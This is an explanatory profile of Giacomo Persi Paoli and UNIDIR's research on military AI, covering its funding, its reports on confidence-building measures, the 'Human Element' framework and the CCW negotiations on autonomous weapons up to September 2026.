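# Giacomo Persi Paoli and UNIDIR's work on military AI and confidence-building measures

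## Who is Giacomo Persi Paoli, and what does UNIDIR do?

Giacomo Persi Paoli is a former Italian Navy officer who researches arms control and emerging technology. Until the summer of 2026 he headed the Security and Technology Programme of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research institute within the UN, based in Geneva. The programme studies how digital technologies affect peace and security between states. One of its main subjects is military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. While he was there, military AI became a regular subject of UN diplomacy, and UNIDIR became a place where diplomats could learn about it.

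### From the navy to Geneva

Persi Paoli spent 14 years as a warfare officer, the type of naval officer who runs a ship's operations. His service included counter-piracy work off the Horn of Africa and migration surveillance and rescue in the southern Mediterranean, according to *Dr Giacomo Persi Paoli*, a profile by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He earned master's degrees in political science at Pisa and in international affairs and diplomacy at Trieste, and later a doctorate in economic theory and institutions at the University of Rome Tor Vergata.

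Persi Paoli entered arms control through work on small arms while still in the military. A 2011 profile by the Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) in Ottawa described him as a serving naval officer, a doctoral candidate and a consultant to the Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva. By then he had already worked for UNIDIR as lead researcher on a project about marking small arms after manufacture. Such marks help investigators trace lost or diverted weapons. The project led to a comparative study of marking rules and practices in 2009, and he followed it with a review of marking technologies.

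After the navy, he spent years at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, before taking up military AI at UNIDIR. He rose to associate director, led RAND Europe's portfolio on science, technology and innovation in defence and security, and directed its Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies, which worked on scenario planning and strategic forecasting. CSaP lists the UN, NATO, the European Commission and the British defence ministry among his clients there.

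He probably returned to UNIDIR in the second half of 2019 or early in 2020. The Cambridge profile lists him at RAND Europe and links him to a conference on 26 June 2019. In 2020 UNIDIR published *Modernizing Arms Control*, a report on AI in military decision-making that he wrote with colleagues.

His UNIDIR staff profile, *Giacomo Persi Paoli*, online in December 2025, lists two advisory roles he took on alongside his post there. He sat on the group of experts that advised the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international panel that grew out of a series of intergovernmental summits on the subject. He also co-chaired a task force on AI and quantum technology for Think7, the network of think tanks that advises the G7 governments.

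His position changed in 2026. On 17 June he still spoke as head of programme in an interview UNIDIR published as *A new home for AI governance* (2026). By late August the programme's deputy head, Francesca Bosco, was its acting head, according to her UNIDIR staff profile, *Francesca Bosco*, and UNIDIR had advertised the head's post. Bosco had come from Protect.NGO, a digital resilience non-profit, after posts at the World Economic Forum and the UN's crime research institute. She was still acting head in mid-November, when UNIDIR did not include Persi Paoli in the team of its new centre on AI.

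So the handover happened between mid-June and late August. None of these listings gives a reason for it or mentions a new post for him.

### What the institute can and cannot do

UNIDIR began as a French proposal at a special session of the UN General Assembly in 1978. It opened in Geneva in 1980 as part of the UN's training institute. According to a United Nations history of its activities, the Assembly decided in 1982 that UNIDIR should work as an autonomous institution. Its statute took effect in 1985.

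UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN. The Secretary-General appoints its director, the Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament serves as its board of trustees, and the director reports to the General Assembly every year. Its autonomy lies in its mandate for independent research. According to a 2018 United Nations report, member states wanted objective studies to "facilitate negotiated progress on disarmament" and to help all states take part in an informed way. The second aim matters most to small delegations, which may have one diplomat covering nuclear weapons, cyber operations and AI.

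UNIDIR does research, gives advice, holds events and trains diplomats. Its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) records 132 publications and 175 events in 2025. The best attended event was its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which drew more than 500 people to Geneva and another 6,000 online. The institute briefed members of the Security Council twice that year, once at an informal meeting on AI. It also trained 47 diplomats in its annual disarmament orientation course, run with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. These figures mostly measure activity, and they don't show whether any government changed its policy afterwards.

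Two cases in the same report come closer to showing UNIDIR's influence. UNIDIR served as technical adviser to a group of government experts reviewing the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which states report their arms transfers. Its research on small armed uncrewed vessels led to a proposal to widen the Register's scope, though states decide whether to adopt such a proposal.

The other case concerns a confidence-building measure (CBM). CBMs are usually voluntary steps, such as sharing information or opening a hotline, that reduce mistrust between states and the risk of accidental conflict. This one is a worldwide directory, set up by states, of officials to contact about a serious cyber incident. UNIDIR helped the chair of the UN working group on cyber security design and run the first simulation exercise to practise using it, with more than 130 contact officials from some 80 countries.

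Under its mandate, UNIDIR does not negotiate treaties or speak for any government, and it cannot make law. Its recommendations are not binding, even on the UN members that fund them. A measure proposed by Persi Paoli or a colleague takes effect only if states adopt it.

### Who pays for the work

UNIDIR is funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions. Its revenue in 2025 was $12.7 million, of which about $786,000 came from the UN's regular budget. That grant covers the posts of the director and the executive officer, along with some briefings and events. The research programmes, including Security and Technology, depend on donors.

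UNIDIR had 44 donors in 2025. The European Union gave $2.03 million and Germany $1.97 million, together more than a third of all voluntary contributions. Switzerland, Norway and Italy each gave between $900,000 and $1 million. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed: $388,085 from the United Kingdom, $201,266 from France, $149,589 from the United States, $100,000 from Russia and $20,000 from China. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States that year, about twice what the country gave.

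Microsoft paid $250,000 in 2025 and another $30,000 in the first quarter of 2026. An earlier version of UNIDIR's *Funding and support* lists the company as a donor for 2022–2024. Microsoft is also a partner in the programme's AI work, and launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) with UNIDIR in March 2024. Its 2025 payment was only a little over 2 per cent of voluntary contributions, but it was more than France, the United States, Russia or China gave. The accounts record contributions to the institute as a whole, not by programme, so they do not show how much of the AI research any one government or company paid for.

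In a February 2026 overview, UNIDIR argued that support from donors around the globe, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, "both reflects and ..." its independence. The argument has some merit, because rival donors are unlikely to want the same conclusions and no single donor provides even a fifth of UNIDIR's income.

The argument is weaker for the choice of subjects. In 2025, 44 per cent of donor revenue was tightly earmarked, meaning that the donor specified closely how it should be used. Another 49 per cent was tied more loosely to a programme, and only 7 per cent had no restrictions. Donors can therefore influence what UNIDIR studies without influencing its conclusions. The tightly earmarked share had fallen from 59 per cent in 2024, and the institute continues to ask for unrestricted money.

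UNIDIR is making this request while its finances are weak. Its revenue fell by $1.6 million between 2024 and 2025, and it drew on funds from earlier years to keep its work going. It also froze new positions, restricted travel and left the post of deputy director vacant. Under its cautious forecast, spending in 2027 will exceed revenue by $4.2 million.

### The programme and its authors

Security and Technology is the largest of UNIDIR's programmes, with 20.5 of the institute's 77 full-time posts in 2025. Thirteen of those are research posts, covering cyber security, AI, autonomous weapons, uncrewed vehicles and, more recently, quantum computing. The programme also maintains the AI Policy Portal, an online map of national and international policies on AI, and a similar portal for cyber policy. The head of programme works in New York, where the General Assembly meets, although UNIDIR is based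 in Geneva.

Several researchers appear repeatedly in the AI work. Ioana Puscas and Yasmin Afina are senior researchers in the programme, and both belong to the team of the AI centre that UNIDIR opened in 2026. According to her biography in IAI's *EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (2023), Afina works on the intersection of international security, international law and AI. Sarah Grand-Clément divided her time between this programme and the one on conventional arms, according to UNIDIR's *Security and Technology*, a staff list from when Persi Paoli was head. It also lists Federico Mantellassi and Shimona Mohan as researchers, and Ingvild Bode and Zena Assaad, who hold university posts, as fellows.

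With this many authors, Persi Paoli's own views have to be taken from the texts he signed and from his talks and interviews. A head of programme has real influence over the agenda. According to the UNIDIR vacancy notice for the post, the holder "develops a vision or direction for work" and draws up strategies for the field. He therefore shares responsibility for what the programme chose to examine, but a report's findings belong to the people named on it. If Puscas or Afina wrote a study alone, his position at the time is evidence that the programme considered the subject worth studying, but not that he agreed with every recommendation. Supervising a study would tie him to it more closely, but he can be linked to it in this way only where the report credits him as supervisor.

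In a June 2026 interview, UNIDIR put questions to both Persi Paoli and Robin Geiss, the institute's director. Geiss complained that efforts to govern AI run in parallel without connecting. Persi Paoli made a narrower point, that questions such as military applications and strategic stability have often ended up in specialised and fragmented settings. The two remarks are compatible, but crediting both to "UNIDIR" would obscure the difference between them.

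### The terms and the talks

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a human who decides. For example, a program might rank possible targets for an officer. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but states have not agreed on a legal definition. International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight and protects civilians, applies whichever kind of system an army uses.

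Diplomats handle these matters in two tracks. On autonomous weapons, states meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed the subject since 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block an outcome. The track on military AI more broadly is newer and less formal. Part of it takes place outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023 and included one in February 2026. Inside the UN, the Secretary-General has asked for views on the military use of AI, the General Assembly's disarmament committee has taken up the subject, and Geneva hosted informal exchanges on it in June 2026. UNIDIR works in both tracks. It supports the GGE, and it held consultations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East before the 2026 summit.

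## What risks does he see in military AI, and how could confidence-building measures reduce them?

Persi Paoli's fullest written argument about military AI is in *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020). He and three co-authors asked whether the familiar tools of arms control could reduce the risks of decision-support systems, software that advises officers and is not itself a weapon. The co-authors were Kerstin Vignard, who led UNIDIR's support for UN talks on cyber security; David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist; and Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador.

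Arms control diplomats had paid little attention to decision-support systems, largely because a human always makes the decision. The four authors thought this was not enough of a safeguard. Armed forces can add advisory software to existing routines without the oversight and testing they require for weapons, so it may spread quickly. An officer who does not understand the software's limits can make a destabilising decision in good faith.

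### Three sources of risk

Persi Paoli and colleagues trace the risks to the technology, the people who use it and the environment in which they use it. Their first concern about the technology is that many military questions have no clear right answer. For example, "hostile action" has no sharp boundary, unlike the presence of a dog in an image. Two observers who know different local customs may disagree about the same behaviour, but a classifier will still label it. Training data also reflects past conditions and prejudices, so a system that performed well in one conflict may make surprising errors in the next. A designer who reduces one kind of bias may increase another.

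Deep learning systems are also hard to explain, even for their developers. Military secrecy makes this worse, creating what have been called "double black boxes", or opaque systems inside opaque organisations. Outside reviewers examine some civilian uses of AI in government, but they are unlikely to get the same access to military software.

Some users can accept a system's output without question, which psychologists call automation bias, while others can reject good advice simply because an algorithm produced it. Having a human in charge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless that person is trained to recognize when the system is likely to be wrong.

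Military systems also face adversaries who want them to fail. In one well-known experiment, researchers altered a plastic turtle so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle. Similar deception in war could lead to civilian deaths or friendly fire. Systems can also interact in ways that none of their designers foresaw. One example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe nearly $1 trillion off US share values within minutes.

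### Escalation that nobody intends

The report takes four aims from the literature on arms control. Stability means removing incentives to attack first and lowering the risk of accidental war or escalation. Safety means reducing the dangers of military operations themselves. Legality means compatibility with international law, and efficacy means giving states enough incentive to carry out the controls they agree to.

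The central argument concerns safety and stability. Specialists have usually treated safety as a matter of risk and accidents, and stability as a matter of escalation, which they assume is deliberate. That assumption weakens when officers hand part of a decision to software they don't understand well enough. A safety failure can then become a stability failure, because unpredictable software can lead one side to escalate when neither government meant to.

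The Flash Crash supports this argument only in part. Trading algorithms placed orders themselves, whereas a decision-support system needs a human to act on its advice. For the analogy to hold, officers on both sides must be so rushed, or so trusting, that they approve whatever the software recommends. That is plausible in air or missile defence, where officers may have only minutes to decide, but much less so in planning that takes days. The report also describes a slower, more deliberate route to instability, in which heavy use of AI by some powers pushes others to build up their forces or to deploy early.

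### What each tool of arms control could do

Persi Paoli and his co-authors did not expect states to negotiate a single treaty on military AI in the foreseeable future. Two decades of UN talks on cyber security had produced neither a binding agreement nor a definition of a cyber weapon. They saw more promise in an existing treaty, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires parties to review whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare are lawful. States could agree that decision-support systems count as "means or methods" and so need a review.

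That would require lawyers to review advisory software before a headquarters uses it. But each state runs its own reviews, often in secret, and the usual reliability tests suit AI poorly because its performance depends so much on context. The reviews also assess whether a tool is lawful, and a lawful tool can still produce a wrong assessment of a crisis.

Export controls are an immediate and practical way to limit who obtains a technology, but they are hard to enforce on code. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on sensitive exports, added intrusion software to their lists. The wording was so broad that it also covered tools security researchers use to find and fix weaknesses. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore considered controls on AI chips, cloud services and chip-making equipment, or on specific applications. Such controls limit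 access to AI but do little to change how a state uses the AI it already has.

A national directive governs how a country's military uses AI. A government can use it to define terms, assign responsibility at each stage of a system's life, and set conditions for testing and human involvement. The US directive on autonomy in weapons influenced other states' positions, and the report suggested that CCW members could draft a model for governments that want guidance. A directive binds only the government that issues it. Technology also soon overtakes such documents, so the report recommends reviewing them about every five years.

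Norms and standards can go further. Persi Paoli and his co-authors thought the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which CCW members endorsed in 2019, could be a starting point for other military uses of AI. They were more specific about technical standards for predictability and explainability, which would let one government tell another in a crisis that a system met a published standard that both understood. Voluntary standards can also become legal or commercial requirements over time. In 2020, though, AI standards were not mature enough to certify military decision-support systems.

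Confidence-building measures are the last tool the report covers, and the one it describes in the most practical detail. A government could publish its AI policies, its testing procedures and the way it conducts legal reviews, while keeping the results of those reviews secret. Officials could hold regular talks, which are often valuable more for the contacts they create than for what anyone says. Scientists could exchange unclassified work on the risks of particular applications, perhaps at a neutral research centre similar to CERN. The main weakness was the lack of a forum. Talks between governments remained ad hoc because there was no international agreement on military AI to attach them to.

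According to the report, "softer" tools such as standards and CBMs are likely to do better than a treaty in the short term, even though states may find them hard to verify and enforce. Companies develop much of the technology for civilian use, relations between the major powers are poor, and code is intangible. A treaty would have to overcome these obstacles before it had any effect, while one government, or a few like-minded ones, can start publishing policies straight away. This argument is about feasibility and does not show that a measure states accept easily will be strong enough to prevent a crisis.

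### An illustration: a misread naval exercise

In this invented example, ships from two rival states, A and B, patrol the same strait. During an exercise, A's ships turn sharply towards B's patrol and switch on their targeting radars. B's decision-support system classifies the manoeuvre as the start of an attack and recommends that the commander prepare to fire.

The first fault is technical. B's system may mistake A's exercise for an attack because the two can look the same from outside, and its training data may have included few similar manoeuvres. Automation bias compounds the error if B's commander accepts the label without checking it. If B's ships then go on alert and A's software classifies that as hostile, both systems are escalating a crisis that neither government wants.

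Advance notification of the exercise would have given B's commander a reason to doubt the alarm. But notification would not help with an unplanned manoeuvre, and a state preparing a surprise attack could announce an exercise as cover. B's officials could use a hotline to ask what the ships were doing, but they would have to get through before the commander had to act, and then decide whether to believe the answer.

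If B had published a policy requiring an officer to check any such alarm against a second source before firing, A's officers would have less reason to fear an automatic response. But B would learn nothing about A's intentions, and A could not confirm that B's crews followed the rule. All of these measures give people information and time to overrule the faulty classification rather than correcting it, so they help less as responses become faster and more automatic.

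### Puscas's project on confidence-building measures

Ioana Puscas examined this question in a UNIDIR project that ran from 2022 to 2024, and she is the sole author of its three reports. According to the acknowledgements, Persi Paoli advised on all three and reviewed the last.

The project began with a framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), which extended the 2020 argument about unintended escalation to systems that work correctly. Puscas wrote that clashes short of war rarely escalate because human commanders tend to look for a way out, but software may recommend a course that an experienced commander would have avoided. She also described a proposal by the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the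 United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their navies and gave notice of exercises.

Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, then divided the risks into two groups. The technological risks are safety failures, cyber attacks on AI systems, and problems between humans and machines. These correspond closely to the sources of risk in the 2020 report. The global security risks are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation, including the use of AI to help develop weapons of mass destruction. The two groups are linked, since a fragile system can malfunction and cause a miscalculation. Puscas did not rank the risks because she left states to choose their own priorities.

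The last report, Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* of 2024, subtitled *A Multilateral Perspective*, put specific measures to governments. At a closed workshop in late May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups discussed a list of possible CBMs. They scored each option from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. Some of the average scores were:

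| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for high-risk uses, for example in a political declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
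| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates most readily accepted a measure that a government can take alone. They expected the greatest impact from agreed principles for high-risk uses, which require a firmer commitment. They rated talks between armed forces highly for both acceptability and impact. New institutions met the most resistance, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Puscas suggested that some states feared duplicating existing work or lacked the diplomats to attend more meetings.

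These results are weak evidence of what governments would do. Puscas did not report how many delegates took part or how many answered, and she cautioned that a larger group might have produced different scores. With so many averages close to 3, small differences mean little. The list did not include a crisis hotline or advance notification of exercises, the two measures that would help most directly in the naval example. In discussion, delegates did raise incident reporting and some way of signalling that a system was behaving unexpectedly.

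### What had changed by 2025

Persi Paoli was one of six contributors to a later UNIDIR road map, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). It followed General Assembly resolution 79/239, the Assembly's first on military AI, and covers all military uses of AI, whereas the 2020 report covered only decision support.

Most of the earlier risks remain, including poor data, opacity, deception by adversaries and misplaced trust. Unintended escalation is now a greater concern. The contributors describe "flash wars", in which opposing systems react to each other within microseconds, and they think AI agents make this more plausible. They also emphasise that good performance in one setting does not carry over to others, so a system that passes its tests in a desert may fail in snow.

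The larger change is in who might cause harm. The 2020 paper set aside malicious use by non-state groups, while the 2025 road map treats the spread of AI to armed groups as a separate security risk. The road map also gives much more space to disinformation, such as fake videos that confuse civilians or military units during a conflict. In 2020 the main concern about an arms race was that talk of one would encourage secrecy and hasty deployment. Persi Paoli and his colleagues kept that concern in 2025 and added the danger that the competition itself could destabilise relations between states.

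Their proposals for CBMs had also become more concrete. They included notifications of certain exercises or deployments involving AI, joint groups of military technical experts, and a mechanism for reporting incidents and near misses. The road map recommends developing these measures through a new UN process, which would provide the forum that was missing in 2020. At the previous year's workshop, however, the proposal for a new UN expert group had received the lowest scores. That group would have dealt only with CBMs, while the UN process would cover military AI as a whole, but the worry about too many meetings applies to both.

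### How strong is the case?

Verification is the hardest problem because inspectors can count missiles but cannot establish from outside how an algorithm will behave or which version a military unit has installed. Persi Paoli and colleagues acknowledged this in a 2020 report, which nevertheless lists verifiability among the characteristics of successful CBMs. Some measures avoid the difficulty because other states can observe whether an announced exercise takes place or test whether a hotline works. A promise that humans will check a system's advice is much harder to confirm.

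Reporting systems can fall short, as experience with biological weapons shows. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information on laboratories and research, but their submissions have been few and inconsistent. Puscas reports that some governments lack trained staff, although unwillingness is the bigger obstacle. Honest mistakes can also damage trust, for example when a declaration conflicts with public information about a country's research. In her framing paper, Puscas also warned of deception, selective compliance and policy changes after shifts in domestic politics.

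Disclosure also carries risks, since a detailed report of a near miss could show an adversary how to fool the system next time. The 2020 answer was to publish procedures but withhold results, and to let scientists discuss risks without classified material. This protects secrets but leaves out much of what a worried neighbour would want to know. The conflict between secrecy and openness is probably sharpest for incident reports, because the technical details that would help others avoid a failure would often help an enemy cause it.

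Some states also fear that voluntary measures will replace law. In the CCW talks, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines insisted that CBMs must not substitute for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom replied that CBMs do not rule out a treaty, and that states would need them to implement one. Puscas agrees that CBMs cannot replace treaties, and the 2025 road map leaves room for binding rules on particular uses. CBMs and a treaty are therefore compatible in principle, but the worry remains that governments opposed to a treaty will use CBMs as a reason to delay it.

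Supporters outside UNIDIR make a similarly modest claim. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre called CBMs no panacea but thought they could make inadvertent war less likely. The history of the hotline between Washington and Moscow fits that cautious view. They set it up in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, which shows that rivals will use such a channel under pressure, but not what would have happened without one.

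After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles measures that Puscas and Persi Paoli had discussed, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that UNIDIR influenced it, since there are much older precedents from the Cold War. The channel is also bilateral, whereas UNIDIR's project looked for measures that many states could share. In a crisis between the two powers, it could serve the same purpose as the hotline in the naval example, provided that officials answer it quickly and believe one another.

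## What have he and UNIDIR contributed to the debate on autonomous weapons?

Persi Paoli's main contribution is a 2020 framework, written with Merel Ekelhof, that shows that many people shape an attack before anyone launches a weapon. UNIDIR also published technical studies and ran exercises for the diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW. The main dispute in those talks is legal, since most governments want a binding treaty while several with advanced weapons programmes prefer voluntary rules.

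### The dispute in the CCW

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty. States add protocols to it, each covering one kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite it as a case where states banned a weapon before anyone used it in war. States adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties decided to set up the GGE, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The talks produced their first substantial agreement in 2019, when the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also allow people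 to exercise judgement at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any particular weapon.

Supporters of a treaty want to go further. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a new protocol in 2026, and the Non-Aligned Movement also called for a binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest.

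The United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), written for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes the reasons the United States gave in a working paper of 4 November 2026. The United States argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and can apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also argued that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Japan took a similar view in 2024 on whether rules should be binding, although it said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement.

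The two sides agree that existing law applies but disagree about whether it is specific enough. A commander must already distinguish civilians from combatants, for example, but no treaty limits how long an autonomous weapon can search for a target or how large an area it can cover. Supporters want states to set such limits in law. Opponents doubt that one set of limits would suit weapons as different as a missile defence system and a small drone.

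The consensus rule gives the opponents an advantage because any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The expert group must also adopt its reports by consensus, according to a mandate reproduced by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The previous review conference, in December 2021, ended without binding controls after eight years of discussion (Klare, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, 2022).

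### The Human Element

Many governments say that humans must keep control of autonomous weapons, but they do not agree on what control means. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) tried to give them a common starting point in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, an infographic with a short text. Ekelhof is a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces select and attack targets. The central image is an iceberg. The weapon in use is the visible tip, and below the surface are the decisions that led to it, with the political ones at the bottom.

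The framework has three levels of command. Strategic command turns a political aim into military objectives, operational command turns those objectives into tasks, and tactical command directs the units and weapons that carry them out.

An invented example shows how each level shapes an attack. A government wants its aircraft to fly safely over a border region. At the strategic level, ministers and senior commanders decide to weaken the enemy's air defences there and forbid strikes in towns. At the operational level, officers at headquarters choose mobile radars as the targets and assign a weapon that searches for radar signals and attacks the source by itself. They limit it to one valley for two hours. At the tactical level, the local commander checks recent reports of civilians in the valley and orders the launch. Forty minutes later, the weapon detects a radar and destroys it.

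People chose the type of target, the area, the duration and the weapon, but nobody approved the strike on that particular radar. A mistake in any of those choices could have killed civilians. If headquarters had drawn the search area around a village, the launch crew might not have known enough to notice.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's framework adds to the common idea of control as a person approving each strike. An officer who sees a label on a screen and has ten seconds to respond can approve an attack without really understanding it. The planners who set the limits that morning may have had more information and time. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli noted that most participants in the debate already wanted control to mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment. Their framework helps delegates specify where else control should come from.

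A weakness of spreading control over many people is that it may blur responsibility. Suppose the radar in the example was parked beside a clinic. The ministers never chose that radar, the planners used a map that did not show the clinic, and the crew stayed within its orders, so each group can blame another.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's framework gives part of an answer by listing the law that applies to each decision. Political leaders must have a lawful reason to use force, while commanders at every level must comply with rules such as distinction and proportionality. They also note that Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Investigators could use such a list to work out who should have checked the map. It would help less if everyone had taken reasonable care and the weapon still hit the clinic.

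A government could also use the framework to claim that early decisions are control enough. That claim is weak when conditions change after launch, for instance if medics set up a clinic while the weapon is searching. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, its case for a new protocol, that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what they will hit. Early decisions can still provide real control if the area is small, the time is short and civilians are unlikely to enter, but they would provide very little if the weapon searched a large city for a whole day.

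The framework covers planned attacks and "dynamic" ones, which forces carry out quickly against targets they find late, but it excludes self-defence and direct contact between enemy forces. Defensive systems often leave the least time for human judgement, so the framework leaves out some of the hardest questions about control. Its terms also come partly from Western military doctrine, although Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought the underlying concepts applied more widely.

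Neither the infographic nor its text includes a position on a ban on autonomous weapons. The reports Persi Paoli co-wrote in 2020 and 2025 do not show whether he supports one either, because their remarks on treaties concern military AI as a whole.

### Prediction, data and bias

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's framework shows where humans make decisions, but those decisions amount to control only if people have some idea of what the weapon will do. UNIDIR published three studies on related problems while Persi Paoli headed the programme, though he is not an author of any of them.

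In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on drones and surveillance, distinguished a system's predictability, or how far people can anticipate its behaviour, from its understandability, or how far they can grasp why it behaves that way. A system can have one without the other. For example, an operator may know from long experience that a system works well in the desert without knowing how it recognises a vehicle.

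Holland Michel also distinguished two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs as well in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability is whether people can anticipate its particular actions on a mission. His example was a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be highly reliable, but its operators can't know what it will find underground, so they can't predict exactly what it will do. Better engineering will not remove this uncertainty, because armed forces use autonomous systems partly for situations they cannot foresee.

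In *Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel examined failures that occur when conditions in war differ from a system's training data. Users can know that such failures will happen without knowing when, or what form they will take. This matters for responsibility because commanders who knew that some kind of failure was likely can't call the result a pure accident, but they may not have intended or foreseen the specific harm.

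Katherine Chandler, a Georgetown University scholar who has written on drones, argued in *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021) that assumptions about gender can enter a system at any stage, from data collection to use by soldiers, and that a more balanced dataset alone won't remove them. For example, software that treats men of fighting age as likely combatants would put civilian men at greater risk and might overlook women who fight.

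All three studies predate today's AI agents and the large models behind them. Those models learn from far more data and handle unfamiliar situations better than the narrow systems of 2020, so the studies' accounts of what AI can do are partly out of date. Holland Michel's distinctions have held up better. A more capable system may be more reliable but also harder to predict, because its users give it broader tasks.

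### Exercises and comparisons for delegates

UNIDIR also put this research to practical use, publishing a summary in 2021 of tabletop exercises on the human element in which participants discussed scenarios involving autonomous weapons. Participants in such exercises have to be specific, so two delegates who both support "human control" may find that only one of them would allow the two-hour radar search.

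In 2022, Alisha Anand and Ioana Puscas, then UNIDIR researchers, published a resource paper comparing governments' proposals, which ranged from a new protocol to non-binding principles. Such a comparison probably most helps small delegations that can't follow every working paper, and it lets UNIDIR inform the talks without choosing a side. It can show where proposals overlap, but governments may still not accept the overlap as a basis for law.

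### The General Assembly and the 2026 deadline

In his July 2023 policy brief, *New Agenda for Peace*, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. UNIDIR and Persi Paoli do not necessarily share his position.

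The General Assembly took up the subject in the same year. It decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions cannot oblige states to negotiate or disarm. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to gather governments' views. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. A third, in late 2025, encouraged the CCW parties to finish their work with a view to future negotiations.

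The Assembly's language became stronger on 29 October 2026, when its disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The total had changed little since 2024, but opposition among the leading military powers grew, as the United States had not been among the three opponents that year.

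Support for formal talks was also growing in Geneva. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF (2026).

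Even so, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that month that Guterres's deadline would realistically be missed, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The experts were still trying to agree on a non-binding text. To produce a treaty by December, they would have had to finish that text, win a mandate to negotiate and complete the negotiations within about nine months.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

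The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September. Its description of an autonomous weapon is close to the usual one but excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time.

The agreed measures resemble the early decisions in *The Human Element*. Under these measures, states should use the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The resemblance does not prove that UNIDIR influenced the text, because the 2019 principles had already mentioned control at different stages and many others had proposed similar limits.

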